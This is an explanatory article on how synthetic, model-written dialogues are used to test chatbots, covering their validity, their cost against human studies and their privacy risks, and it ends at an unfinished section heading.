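# Synthetic dialogue datasets written by language models: why evaluators use them and how far their results can be trusted

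## What synthetic dialogue datasets are and how they are made

A synthetic dialogue is a conversation in which a language model wrote at least the user's side. Researchers and companies collect such conversations into datasets, or generate them on the spot, to test chatbots, customer-service agents, tutors and other systems that people talk to. Recording real conversations or paying people to hold them costs more and can expose what people said in private. Test material from language models is now common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests of language models) from conferences held between 2018 and 2024 and found that 31.2% used test items generated with a language model.

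The word "synthetic" comes from statistics. The US Census Bureau defines a synthetic dataset as one that contains none of the original records, matches their relevant statistical properties, and does not allow anyone to recover the originals. In *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets for Dialogue Processing in Clinical Contexts*, Bedrick, Doğruöz and Nisioi (2025) point out that this definition works for tables of numbers but much less well for conversations, because it is hard to say which statistics a conversation would have to match. They also treat dialogues as synthetic to different degrees. When a doctor and a volunteer act out a consultation, for example, the exchange is real but the illness is invented. Semi-real dialogues fall between recorded and fully generated ones and keep some human material. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts two counselling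 datasets in this middle group: AnnoMI, in which professionals perform the sessions, and PsyDial, which keeps the turns of real counsellors and has a model rewrite the patients' turns.

### Why the test has to be a conversation

Suppose an online shop wants to test a chatbot that handles refunds. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, or within a year if the product is faulty. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle 34 days after buying it, but doesn't mention that it leaks. A good chatbot asks what is wrong and then grants the refund, while a poor one refuses because the 30 days have passed. A test that puts all the facts into one question misses this difference, because both chatbots would grant the refund once they had read about the leak.

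Scores on the two kinds of test can differ widely. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on six tasks, first with a complete instruction and then in a simulated conversation that began with an incomplete request. Performance fell by 39% on average. The models tended to guess what the user wanted, produce a full answer too soon, and then rely on it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between what the user means and how the model interprets it, not to a lack of ability.

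On either explanation, the failure comes from the conversation. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking conversations that models consistently failed and moving all the user's facts and constraints into a single prompt. A substantial share of the failures became passes.

### Roles and formats

A language model can fill three roles in such a test: generator, model under test and judge. The generator writes the test dialogues in advance. A model that instead plays the user live, answering turn by turn, is called a simulated user. The model under test is the one whose behaviour the evaluation is meant to measure, and the judge scores its replies. Sometimes one model fills all three roles.

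*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes the live version as a loop. At turn t, the simulated user writes a message based on its private information I_u, a message style S_u and the conversation so far, H_{t−1}. The model under test replies using its own information I_a, the same history and the new message. After the last turn, a rater scores either the whole conversation or its product, such as a finished document. I_u and I_a must differ for the test to work, because a refund chatbot that already knew the kettle leaks would not need to ask the user what was wrong.

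The conversations come in three formats. The first is a finished transcript, which contains both sides of the conversation before the test begins. This suits systems that read conversations without taking part in them, such as a program that drafts a doctor's notes from a consultation. Researchers also study the transcripts themselves. Gong and colleagues, for example, traced patients' distress through ten counselling datasets.

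With fixed user turns, someone writes the user's messages beforehand, and the model under test replies either to every message or only to the last one after a fixed history. Every model gets the same user messages, so results are easy to compare and tests are easy to repeat. But the user cannot react to the model's replies. If the script has the customer mention the leak in her second message, the chatbot gets that information whether or not it asked. *One Battle After Another* (2025) makes the same objection to tests built on static logs, arguing that a model's earlier replies should influence where the conversation goes.

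A live simulated user reacts to the model's replies, as real users often do. *PersonaForge* (2026) analyzed people's sessions with AI agents and, using a list of correcting phrases, found explicit complaints about errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. But when the simulated user reacts, no two models face quite the same conversation, and the score depends on the simulated user as well as the model under test.

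Chen and colleagues ran the same 200 test cases in several formats. Models passed 32.5% when they wrote only the final reply after a fixed history, 35.0% when they answered replayed user turns, and 36.5% with a live simulated user. They passed 43.5% when rigid templates delivered the user's facts, probably because the templates left nothing vague or out of place. The first three averages are close, but individual verdicts often changed with the user messages. The researchers took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own live conversation, and gave the failing model the user messages from the successful conversation. In 45.8% of these cases, the verdict changed to a pass. When the passing model received the messages from the failed conversation, 54.2% of passes became failures. Only 3.6% of verdicts changed when a model received the messages from its own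 earlier conversation. This control rules out chance variation in the model's replies as the explanation, but not the variation that a fresh live conversation would have introduced. User turns that look neutral still seem to depend on the model that first answered them, which is a problem for anyone who reuses one set of recorded conversations to compare many systems.

### From a list of scenarios to a score

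Making a dataset starts with a list of situations. The shop might combine ten products, five reasons for return and four purchase dates into 200 scenarios, then write down the correct outcome for each under its policy. Existing material can also supply the list. *Synthetic Dialogue Dataset Generation using LLM Agents* (Abdullin, Molla-Aliod and colleagues, 2024) uses problem descriptions from a competition to generate dialogues for a chatbot that helps people set up linear programming problems. Linear programming is a method for finding the best result under fixed limits, such as the most profitable mix of tables and chairs for a small showroom.

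The next step is to write a persona, a short description of who is talking. *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for this work, provides more than 30 ready-made persona types, including customer, support agent and nurse, each with fields to fill in. The shop's customer could be a retired teacher who writes briefly and is already annoyed. The scenario and persona then go into a prompt such as "You bought a kettle 34 days ago and want a refund. It leaks, but mention this only if asked. Keep your messages short."

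There are two main ways to generate the conversation. In the single-prompt method, one model writes both sides in a single pass from one instruction. In the two-prompt method, two models take turns, or one model alternates between two prompts, each with its own role and goal. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 100 summarised job histories, generating four interviews from each by using both methods with both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A judge model then read pairs of interviews and chose the one less likely to be AI-written. When GPT-4o compared a two-prompt interview with a single-prompt one, it chose the two-prompt interview 71% of the time and the single-prompt interview 2% of the time; the rest were ties. The two-prompt method used about six times as many tokens (the word fragments that models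 process and providers charge for), because each new turn requires sending the whole conversation so far. Every interview was synthetic and the judge was a language model, so the result shows which method looked more human to that judge but not how close either came to a real interview.

Another drawback of single-pass generation for testing is that the model writing the chatbot's question about the kettle already has the information that the kettle leaks, so the two sides only appear to have different information. Abdullin and colleagues avoided this by showing the problem description only to the model that played the user. But using two prompts does not guarantee a free conversation, and a single prompt can dictate nearly all of it. *Automatic Construction of Persian E-Commerce Dialogue Datasets for Conversational Product Search* (2026) describes such a prompt for a set of Persian shopping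 dialogues. The prompt fixes the order of the assistant's questions, forbids the customer to name the brand, and has the customer finally choose a predetermined product.

Two models can keep exchanging thanks for a long time, so a live conversation also needs a stopping rule. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing recommendation systems, offers a simulated user that uses a separate prompt before each message to decide whether to continue. In the linear programming dialogues, the chatbot summarised the problem when it decided it had enough information, and another model component compared the summary with the original description. The simulated user then gave feedback on any errors, or said goodbye if there were none. Abdullin and colleagues cut conversations off at 40 turns, and 97% of the 476 dialogues reached a summary before that.

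Filtering removes bad material, either before or after generation. Chen and colleagues automatically checked each scenario for missing fields, coherence, difficulty, and leaked answers. In the refund test, the last check would reject a scenario whose opening message already mentions the fault. These checks missed some errors. When people audited 100 accepted scenarios, 87% met all three criteria: plausible constraints, a final challenge that follows from the facts given, and a valid standard for passing.

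The last step is scoring. The simplest method is to have a judge model assign a grade. Abdullin and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the original problem each summary recovered, and the average rating was 4.60 out of 5. Chen and colleagues used a model only to extract evidence from the chatbot's final reply, such as whether it offered the refund or cited the fault. Ordinary program code then applied fixed rules to decide pass or fail. Different extracting models led to the same verdict in 92% to 96% of cases, and each agreed with human readers on 88% to 90% of the cases that people audited. Splitting the task this way makes a disputed verdict easier to trace, although somebody still had to decide what counts as a correct answer.

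### τ-bench, the standard live test

For a live test, the shop can keep its scenarios, personas and prompts, and only needs to replace the model that plays the assistant with its own chatbot. The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the company Sierra. It has 115 retail tasks, such as changing an order or returning goods, and 50 airline tasks, such as booking or cancelling a flight. A language model, GPT-4 in the original version, plays the customer from a hidden instruction. The agent under test sees only the conversation, a written policy, and a set of tools for looking up and changing database records.

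At the end, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's replies for any information the customer was supposed to receive. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. In the kettle case, the agent has to issue the right refund, and its tone doesn't affect the result. Scoring this way needs no judge model, which removes one source of error, but the simulated customer can still make mistakes. If it leaves out one of the two requests in its instruction, the database will be wrong at the end and the agent will fail because of the customer's mistake.

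Because the customer's wording changes from run to run, Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure of reliability called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. It falls quickly as k grows. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass^4 of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. For a shop with thousands of similar requests a day, pass^k may be more informative than the success rate on a single attempt.

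*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the user also has tools. In these tasks, the agent must talk the customer through steps on the customer's own phone. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, the revised English original still contains tasks that no agent can solve or that have no single correct outcome.

### How researchers collected dialogues before

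Simulated users are much older than large language models. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) traces them to statistical models of user behaviour from 1997. The agenda-based simulator followed ten years later. It kept the user's goals in a stack and worked through them by hand-written rules, as *MUSE* (2026) explains. Such simulators were cheap and repeatable, but their language varied little, and each new subject needed new rules. Later versions learned from recorded dialogues, which someone first had to obtain. To get more varied language, researchers paid crowd workers to write or act out conversations, and medical schools had long used actors as patients. *DiscussLLM* (2025) describes the shift from this slow, expensive work to generating dialogues with language models, often with two models playing assigned personas. An early large example was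 SODA, a 2023 dataset of everyday conversations written by GPT-3.5, which contains millions of utterances according to *From Tools to Teammates* (2025).

### What a score can support

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, so a test can be valid for one claim and not for another. Bean and colleagues found that just 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object to grand claims that rest on narrow tests. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* turns their framework into questions for policymakers about the claim, the test, and the evidence connecting the two. With synthetic dialogues, the claim is usually about real users but the test involved none, so the connecting evidence matters a great deal, though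 how much a tester needs depends on the claim.

Suppose the refund chatbot passes 80 of 100 conversations with simulated customers. The conclusion that is hardest to justify is an absolute success rate, that the chatbot will resolve 80% of real requests. This holds only if the simulated customers match real ones in everything that affects the outcome, including how often each problem occurs, how clearly people explain it and how soon they give up. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) showed that the success rate can depend on which model plays the customer. With the same agent and the same τ-bench retail tasks, the rate was 67.0% with one user model and 75.9% with another, and there is no more reason to take one figure than the other as the rate with real customers.

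A ranking can be right even when the scores are wrong, because errors that affect all systems equally don't change the order. If simulated customers mention faults more readily than real ones, and this raises every chatbot's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same. But it can be wrong if the error favours one system. Suppose chatbot A always asks what is wrong and succeeds 80% of the time with anybody, while chatbot B never asks and succeeds 82% of the time with talkative simulated customers but 60% with real people. The test would rank B first, although A works better with real people. Dou and colleagues compared ratings from simulated conversations with human ratings of AI maths tutors, across 27 combinations of model and difficulty. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.61 with a basic simulated user and 0.77 when the simulated user had a detailed profile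 of a real person's knowledge and style. That is good enough to separate strong tutors from weak ones, but less reliable for ranking two tutors with nearly the same score.

Synthetic dialogues need the least realism when they are used to show that a failure is possible. If the chatbot once sends a refund to a stranger's card, the flaw exists, however few real customers would trigger it. The tester only has to show that a real customer could have written those messages and that the chatbot was correctly judged to have failed. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists stress tests that would be infeasible with human participants among the uses of simulated users, and Chen and colleagues present their own benchmark as a stress test, not as an estimate of how often such conversations occur. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that none exist. A thousand clean conversations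 show that the chatbot copes with what the simulated customers wrote, but real customers may write something else.

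## What generated dialogues cost compared with human ones

Researchers often justify using generated dialogues by their lower price. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the cost of having people interact with the systems "prohibitive". In published comparisons, human work costs from about 40 to more than 6,000 times as much as a model's. The range is wide partly because some studies priced whole conversations with expert labels, while others priced single sentences or the reading of finished transcripts.

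### Published comparisons

The fullest account of these costs concerns training data. In *Investigating Cost-Efficiency of LLM-Generated Training Data for Conversational Semantic Frame Analysis*, Matta, Huang and colleagues (2024) priced three kinds of data for training a small program to analyze Japanese interviews in which an expert explains how to cook a dish. The program had to find each cooking action, such as frying, and its details, such as time and temperature, which are labeled in the training data. A session here is about ten utterances of dialogue.

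| Data | Sessions | Dialogue text | Labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues, human labels | 1,472 | $6,400 | $6,400 | $12,800 |
| Human dialogues, GPT-4 labels | 2,858 | $12,400 | $370 | $12,800 |
| GPT-4 dialogues, GPT-4 labels | 4,293 | $280 | $560 | $840 |

A fully human session therefore cost about $8.70 and a fully generated one about 20 cents, a ratio of 44 to 1. For the dialogue text alone the ratio was 67 to 1, which is more relevant to someone who needs unlabeled test conversations. The $840 set was 1.5 times the size of the set of human dialogues with machine labels. Matta and colleagues stopped at that size because more generated data no longer improved performance. Their price excludes the cost of the human dialogues used as examples for GPT-4. Each prompt contained eight example dialogues, six of them human, so the method requires some existing real conversations.

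The best way to spend the money depended on the budget. The researchers tested fully generated data at five budgets from $200 to $1,600, and a mix of human and generated data did best at every budget. At $1,600, spending 10% of the money on generated data instead of human data improved performance significantly. At the prices above, that 10% buys about 820 generated sessions, and the other 90% buys about 165 human ones. The researchers expected purely human data to do best from about $6,400 upwards. They found a similar shift when they mixed fully human data with human dialogues labelled by GPT-4. Mixing did best below $6,400 for finding actions and below $3,200 for finding details, with a larger machine-labelled share at lower budgets. Above those levels, human labels alone did best.

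These proportions don't apply directly to testing. Matta and colleagues could see when generated data stopped helping because they scored the trained program on human dialogues. An evaluator who replaces the human test dialogues with generated ones loses that comparison. More generated conversations will make a chatbot's score more precise, but they won't correct a consistent difference between simulated and real customers.

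An earlier and much larger ratio comes from Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*. They repeated a study in which crowd workers reworded requests, such as questions about a bank's opening hours, for an estimated 5 cents per paraphrase. ChatGPT did the same work for about one 600th of the price, with a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in one part of the study and 525 to 1 in the other. These were single sentences, which are much easier to produce than a coherent conversation of many turns.

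The 600-to-1 figure also excludes the researchers' time, including the time they spent checking the ChatGPT paraphrases by hand. If each check took ten seconds and the checker earned $20 an hour, checking 1,000 paraphrases would cost about $56. Writing them cost about 8 cents with ChatGPT and would have cost $50 with crowd workers. If the crowd-written sentences needed the same checking, the totals would be about $56 for ChatGPT and $106 for crowd workers. ChatGPT would still save about $50, but the ratio would fall to roughly 2 to 1.

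The largest recent ratio comes from a company's test of its own chat agent. Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, reports that 108 simulated conversations, including a judge model's scores, cost $0.17 and took 12 minutes. The estimate for two human evaluators was $1,080, or 6,272 times as much. However, the human figure covers only reading and scoring the transcripts, at an assumed 15 minutes each. It leaves out the cost of having people hold the conversations, so it understates the saving. The $0.17 also leaves out some costs, those of the agent being tested and the staff who wrote the 108 scenarios. No one had compared this judge's scores with human ratings, so the two evaluations may not be equally good.

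### What people cost

Collecting conversations between people and chatbots can be quite cheap. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations between students and chatbots, averaging 30 turns. They paid the students with gift cards worth $333 in total, or 83 cents per conversation. They estimated that the same work would have cost $1,077, or $2.69 per conversation, at $20 an hour. Rating the conversations could cost far more. Giving each whole conversation eight scores cost $240, but the most detailed method, in which raters marked 16 kinds of behaviour in every chatbot turn, cost $3,423.

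These figures also show how much Maiorano's ratio depends on the assumed 15 minutes. Finch and colleagues measured a median of 2.8 minutes for the simple scores and 25.6 minutes for the detailed ones, on much longer conversations. If Maiorano's two evaluators needed 2.8 minutes per transcript, their work would cost about $200 and the ratio would fall to roughly 1,200 to 1, which is still a very large saving.

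In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), 146 people held 2,124 conversations and each spent two to three hours on the study. That is about 8 to 12 minutes per conversation, or roughly $3 to $4 at $20 an hour. Such costs limit what researchers attempt. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), a study of customer service chatbots that ask for extra information, recruited six people and had them try only some of the competing systems, citing the high cost of human studies.

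A large study with real people can cost less than its size suggests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked members of the British public to read a medical scenario and decide what the patient should do. The Oxford-led team paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, a total of £2,920.50, and got 2,400 responses at about £1.22 each. Participants had consulted a chatbot for 1,800 of the responses, and the other 600 came from a control group that used whatever sources they liked. A software failure forced the team to replace 98 participants, whom it also paid, adding £220.50.

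The human study also required platform fees, three pilot studies, staff time and the work of seven doctors. Three of the doctors wrote the scenarios, and the other four listed the plausible diagnoses. A test with simulated users would have saved the payments to participants and nearly eight weeks of data collection, but it would still have needed the doctors, so the cost of working out the right answers would have been the same. The team reused the scenarios for 300 simulated conversations, but the results predicted the human ones only weakly at best.

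### What the generation price leaves out

Some generated dialogues are unusable, and the tester pays for those as well. *LUCID* (Stacey, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers produced 4,277 conversations with a virtual assistant, using a sequence of 14 kinds of model call. They followed the rule "if in doubt, discard". A model labelled each user request three times, another model labelled it again with access to the simulated user's instructions, and any disagreement ended the conversation. Only 56% of conversations passed all the checks. If a failed conversation costs as much as a good one, each usable conversation costs about 1.8 times (1/0.56) the price of generating one. The extra cost was probably smaller, because generation stopped at the first error and the researchers kept the sound beginnings of some failed conversations. They still named the cost of the model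 as their main limitation and said it had kept them from generating more.

Strict filtering may also make a test easier. If a model labels a request inconsistently, the request may be faulty, but it may also be ambiguous, as real requests often are, and a chatbot should be tested on some ambiguous requests.

Better generation methods cost more as well. For the two-prompt method, which used six times as many tokens in the job-interview study, De Baer and colleagues give an approximate formula:

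tokens = n·p + (n(n − 1)/2)·a

Here n is the number of utterances, p the length of the instructions and a the average length of an utterance. The first term counts the instructions, which are sent again for every utterance. The second counts the earlier conversation, which grows by one utterance each time. With 200-token instructions and 40-token utterances, a conversation of 16 utterances needs 3,200 + 4,800 = 8,000 tokens. One of 32 utterances needs 26,240, so doubling the length more than triples the number of tokens. At the $0.002 per thousand tokens that Cegin and colleagues paid in 2023, the two conversations would cost only about 2 and 5 cents.

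Simulated users that keep better track of their goals need still more computation. The one that Zheng and colleagues built updates a list of what the customer still wants before writing each message. On retail tasks with the largest model they tried, this raised a combined score for faithful behaviour from 73.1% to 91.3%, according to a judge model. But the extra step used so much computation that they trained smaller models to do the same job. Because prices change quickly, *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, measures cost in tokens per turn and uses the number of actions per turn as a stand-in for time.

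The cost is no longer trivial when the conversations are spoken. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, lists separate charges for the simulated caller, the agent and the judge. A full run takes 1,875 conversations per model because the test repeats its scenarios and adds versions with disturbances. At the stated average of four to five minutes each, that is 125 to 156 hours of conversation per model. The researchers describe full runs as "non-trivial compute investments".

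The biggest cost left out of these comparisons is usually human review. One of LUCID's authors read 200 finished conversations and found wrong labels in only two, but also found unrealistic details in 6% of the conversations. In 6.5%, the user or the assistant did not fully understand the purpose of the request. The automatic checks had focused mainly on the labels. Reviewers also need to know the subject. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) warns that its human raters, who were not all experts in technical support, may have missed unrealistic problems, and suggests that expert review might be crucial before anyone uses such simulators.

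Comparing simulated users with real ones costs even more. For *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), participants saw pairs of messages, one by a real person and one by a model, and chose the one they thought the person wrote. Testing three versions of a simulator on two datasets took 3,600 such choices and cost about $2,880, including fees and taxes. This covered judgments of single messages only, not whole conversations.

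Suppose the refund shop wants 200 live conversations per round and pays people $3 for each, or $600 in total. Simulating all 200 with a judge would cost about 32 cents at Maiorano's rate. If an employee on $20 an hour then spends three minutes reading each transcript, the reading adds $200, so using people costs about three times as much in the first round. In later rounds the employee might read only 20 transcripts, for $20. After ten rounds the shop would have spent about $380 on simulation, compared with $6,000 on people, or about 16 times as much. A comparison with real people on the scale of the Turing-style test would cancel the savings from the first several rounds.

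Simulating users saves the most money when a team runs live tests often. It saves less when the team uses a fixed set of user messages, because real people can write those messages once and the team can reuse them.

### Reasons other than price

With generated dialogues, developers can change an agent and see the effect within hours, which no study with recruited participants allows. Maiorano's team ran its simulated test 21 times between 4 and 12 May 2026, including nine times on the last day. But fast repetition also makes it tempting to stop at a lucky result. The pass rates on 12 May ranged from 57% to 70%, and the agent qualified for release only on the final run, which had the highest rate. The 95% confidence interval for that run was 60% to 77%, which includes all but one of the day's earlier results, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

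A simulated customer can also repeat a task without remembering it. A person who has returned the leaking kettle once knows that mentioning the leak gets the refund, and will probably mention it sooner the next time, so evaluators can't use the same person to measure whether a chatbot succeeds in all of several attempts. A simulated customer starts fresh each time, and evaluators can test two versions of the chatbot on customers with exactly the same instructions. Comparisons made months apart also require the model that plays the customer to stay the same. Cegin and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to reproduce their results exactly, because the provider keeps changing ChatGPT. Using a downloaded model with fixed weights avoids this problem.

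Generated dialogues can also cover situations that rarely occur. If one customer in 500 reports that the kettle gave them an electric shock, the shop would need about 25,000 real conversations to collect 50 such reports, but could generate them with 50 prompts. Stacey and colleagues deliberately included sarcasm, corrections, irrelevant answers and remarks that the assistant overhears, and about a quarter of their conversations contain at least one of these complications. They know where each one occurs, so they can score a system on each type separately. The coverage was uneven, with 250 corrections but just 12 cancelled requests. Generated dialogues also cover only the situations someone thought to request, and Maiorano acknowledges that scenarios written by the development team may not represent what real users do.

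The strongest reason to use generated dialogues may be to spare people harm. A chatbot for people in a mental health crisis needs testing before anyone in crisis uses it, and no responsible researcher would randomly assign such people to a system that might make things worse. Simulated users can't be hurt, so a tester can run the worst cases hundreds of times. Studies with human participants also give up some realism to avoid harm. Bean and colleagues used invented medical cases to limit the risk to participants, and acknowledge that this left out the urgency and stress of actually having the symptoms. In such situations, the practical alternative to a simulated patient is often a healthy person playing one, who has less of an advantage over the model than a real patient would.

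## Whether synthetic dialogues protect privacy

Besides cost, the main reason for generating dialogues is that real ones contain private information. Invented customers have no private information to expose, but many synthetic dialogues are based on real transcripts and can repeat some of the personal information in them.

### What people disclose

WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, gives the clearest view of what people tell chatbots. Researchers also compare simulated users against it. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected the data from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who let them publish the conversations. Users did not need an account, but they had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm it before the chat opened. The first release contained about 1.04 million conversations from some 205,000 IP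 addresses. A later version runs to July 2025, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports 2.5 million conversations in it after filtering.

Before publishing, Zhao and colleagues used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, ran a second detector over a sample of the English conversations and still found personal identifiers in more than 70% of the queries, including a real passport number and access codes for online services. The 70% overstates the danger, because the detector also flags the names of characters in stories and sometimes mistakes program code for a web address. But the detector also misses private information such as mentions of drug use or sexual preferences. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive topics, which can be embarrassing even without a name or number.

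The users had agreed to publication, but the people they mentioned had not. Someone who pastes in a work email or a recommendation letter for a student also discloses the colleague's business or the student's marks. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the researchers who found the leftover data notified WildChat's creators, who took steps to remove it. The creators could not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

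Separate conversations can also reveal more when someone links them. WildChat replaces each IP address with a hash, a code that stays the same for the same address. Zhao and colleagues warned that these codes and the browser information could let others link one user's conversations. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) linked conversations even across different addresses when they seemed to come from the same user, but did not try to identify anyone.

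Counselling sessions reveal even more. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used a model to search real counselling transcripts for 21 personal attributes. The model found evidence of nine per session on average.

Every stored copy of such conversations can leak. In October 2026 the security site Cybernews found an open storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, a service that offers AI models from several companies. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, and that no malicious access had been confirmed. Leaks can also be routine. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, examined the websites of 42 chatbots and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies,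 and nine sent users' exact prompts. Stored chats can also be used as evidence in court, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

### Why removing names is not enough

The usual safeguard is to delete names, addresses and other identifiers before sharing a text. Suppose a clinic does this with its records, and a patient called Alice has a neighbour who knows that Alice recently lost her job, plays bridge on Tuesdays and has had a knee operation. The neighbour can search the records for those three facts. If one record matches, the neighbour learns everything else in it, such as how much Alice drinks.

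Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) automated this attack in *A False Sense of Privacy*. For each record, they gave the attacker three randomly chosen facts from it, reworded. A search program picked the cleaned record that best matched those facts, and a language model judged how much of the original information it contained. They tested the attack on WildChat conversations and on patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. After a commercial Microsoft tool removed the identifiers, the attack still recovered 74% of the information in the patient descriptions.

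The attack recovered 85% from uncleaned text, so the tool lowered the figure by only 11 percentage points. The 74% may not carry over to ordinary medical notes, because exam writers pack each patient description with distinctive symptoms and test results, which makes the patients easy targets. But the tool did no better on WildChat conversations, which are much more varied. The attack again recovered 85% before cleaning and 74% after.

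Synthetic dialogues are supposed to avoid this problem by replacing the text altogether. How far they do so depends on the information available to the generator.

### Dialogues written from an invented scenario

If the refund shop makes up a customer with a leaking kettle and asks a model to write the conversation, it shares no real transcript. The company that runs the model learns something about the shop's refund policy but nothing about its customers. The remaining risk is that the model may have memorised details of real people from its training data and could reproduce them.

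In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for real people in a collection of 1.4 million invented records, including medical histories, legal documents and text messages. Each record starts from a made-up profile whose first name comes from a US government list. They asked an AI research tool to look for real people matching 100 of the profiles. It reported three exact matches, but in each case the age and contact details were quite different. A larger check of about 1,000 profiles found no real people. These searches could only find people with some presence on the web, and they tested the profiles, not every detail that the models later added to the records. Still, the results suggest that the risk from memorised data is small.

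The person writing the scenarios is a more likely source of privacy problems. An employee who bases a scenario on a recent complaint has put a real customer into the test, and nothing in the generated dialogue will show that the customer is real.

### Dialogues rewritten from real transcripts

Evaluators can instead give a model a real transcript and ask it to change the wording and remove personal details. This keeps real customers' problems, which an employee might never think of, but also much of the information that identifies the customers. Xin and colleagues had GPT-4o clean and then paraphrase their texts, and the attack still recovered 67% of the information about the exam patients and 62% of the information in WildChat. In a more thorough method, GPT-4o repeatedly tried to guess eight attributes, such as age, occupation and location, and rewrote the text to prevent the guesses. That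 lowered the figures to 47% and 54%, but did little to protect information outside the eight attributes.

New wording can make a text look safer than it is. For the paraphrased patient descriptions, a measure based on shared words gave a distance of 0.83 from the originals, where 1 means no overlap, while a measure based on meaning gave 0.33. *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated Text* (Chim, Ive and Liakata, 2024) also uses the difference between original and rewritten text as a stand-in for privacy, but adds direct tests, including one in which an attacker tries to pick out the author from about 37,900 users.

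The purchase date, the fault and the order in which the customer mentions them make the kettle conversation a useful test, but together they may also let the customer or a relative recognise it. If the rewriter removes them, the test becomes less useful. In semi-real dialogues such as PsyDial's, the real counsellor's turns can also reveal who the patient is, because they can repeat what the patient said, as in "How have you been sleeping since the divorce?"

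Rewriting also requires a model to read the original transcript. If that model runs on another company's servers, the company receives the full transcript before any protection applies, and a service in between, such as 302.ai, may store a copy. Chim and colleagues note that ethics boards and company rules often forbid sending sensitive data to outside services. Their workaround is to generate the text with a model on the researchers' own machines.

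### Dialogues sampled from a model tuned on private logs

A company with many logs can fine-tune a model on them (train it further) and then have it write new conversations in the same style. No generated conversation corresponds to a particular customer, but the model may still have learned details from individual logs.

The standard way to measure whether synthetic dialogues protect privacy is a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. If the training data were helpline conversations, the mere fact that someone's conversation was included would be sensitive. To measure how well an attack works, researchers plant test records called canaries in the data and see whether the attacker can tell them from similar texts that they left out.

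Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, did this with film reviews and news articles. They prepared 1,000 canaries, included about half of them 12 times each, and fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on the result. The attacker saw only the synthetic texts that the tuned model wrote. It counted how often one word followed another in these texts and used the counts to calculate how likely each canary was. It then compared this likelihood with those calculated the same way for other models, some trained with the canary and some without.

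They report the result as an AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen included canary than to one left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Their summary lists 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news, while the best results in their detailed table are 0.74 and 0.68. With 16 copies of each canary, the attack identified between 4% and 10% of the included ones while wrongly flagging 1% of those left out. The synthetic texts hardly ever repeated eight words in a row from a canary, so the evidence came from slight changes in word frequency rather than copied sentences.

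These conditions favoured the attacker, who had comparison models trained on nearly the same data. Real logs also rarely contain 12 copies of one text, although a customer who writes every week about the same problem comes close. Dialogues, however, are much longer than reviews and give an attacker more to work with. An attacker who could query the tuned model and see its word probabilities did far better, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.999. Releasing a set of generated dialogues is therefore much safer than releasing the model that wrote them.

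How much information leaks also depends on the prompt. When Xin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older and smaller model, on both of their collections, their attack recovered 48% of the information about the exam patients but only 17% of the information in WildChat. For the exam patients, they had prompted the model with each patient's question and answer, which tied every new description to a particular original. A shop that prompted its tuned model with individual customers' order histories would make the same mistake.

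### When synthetic text still counts as personal data

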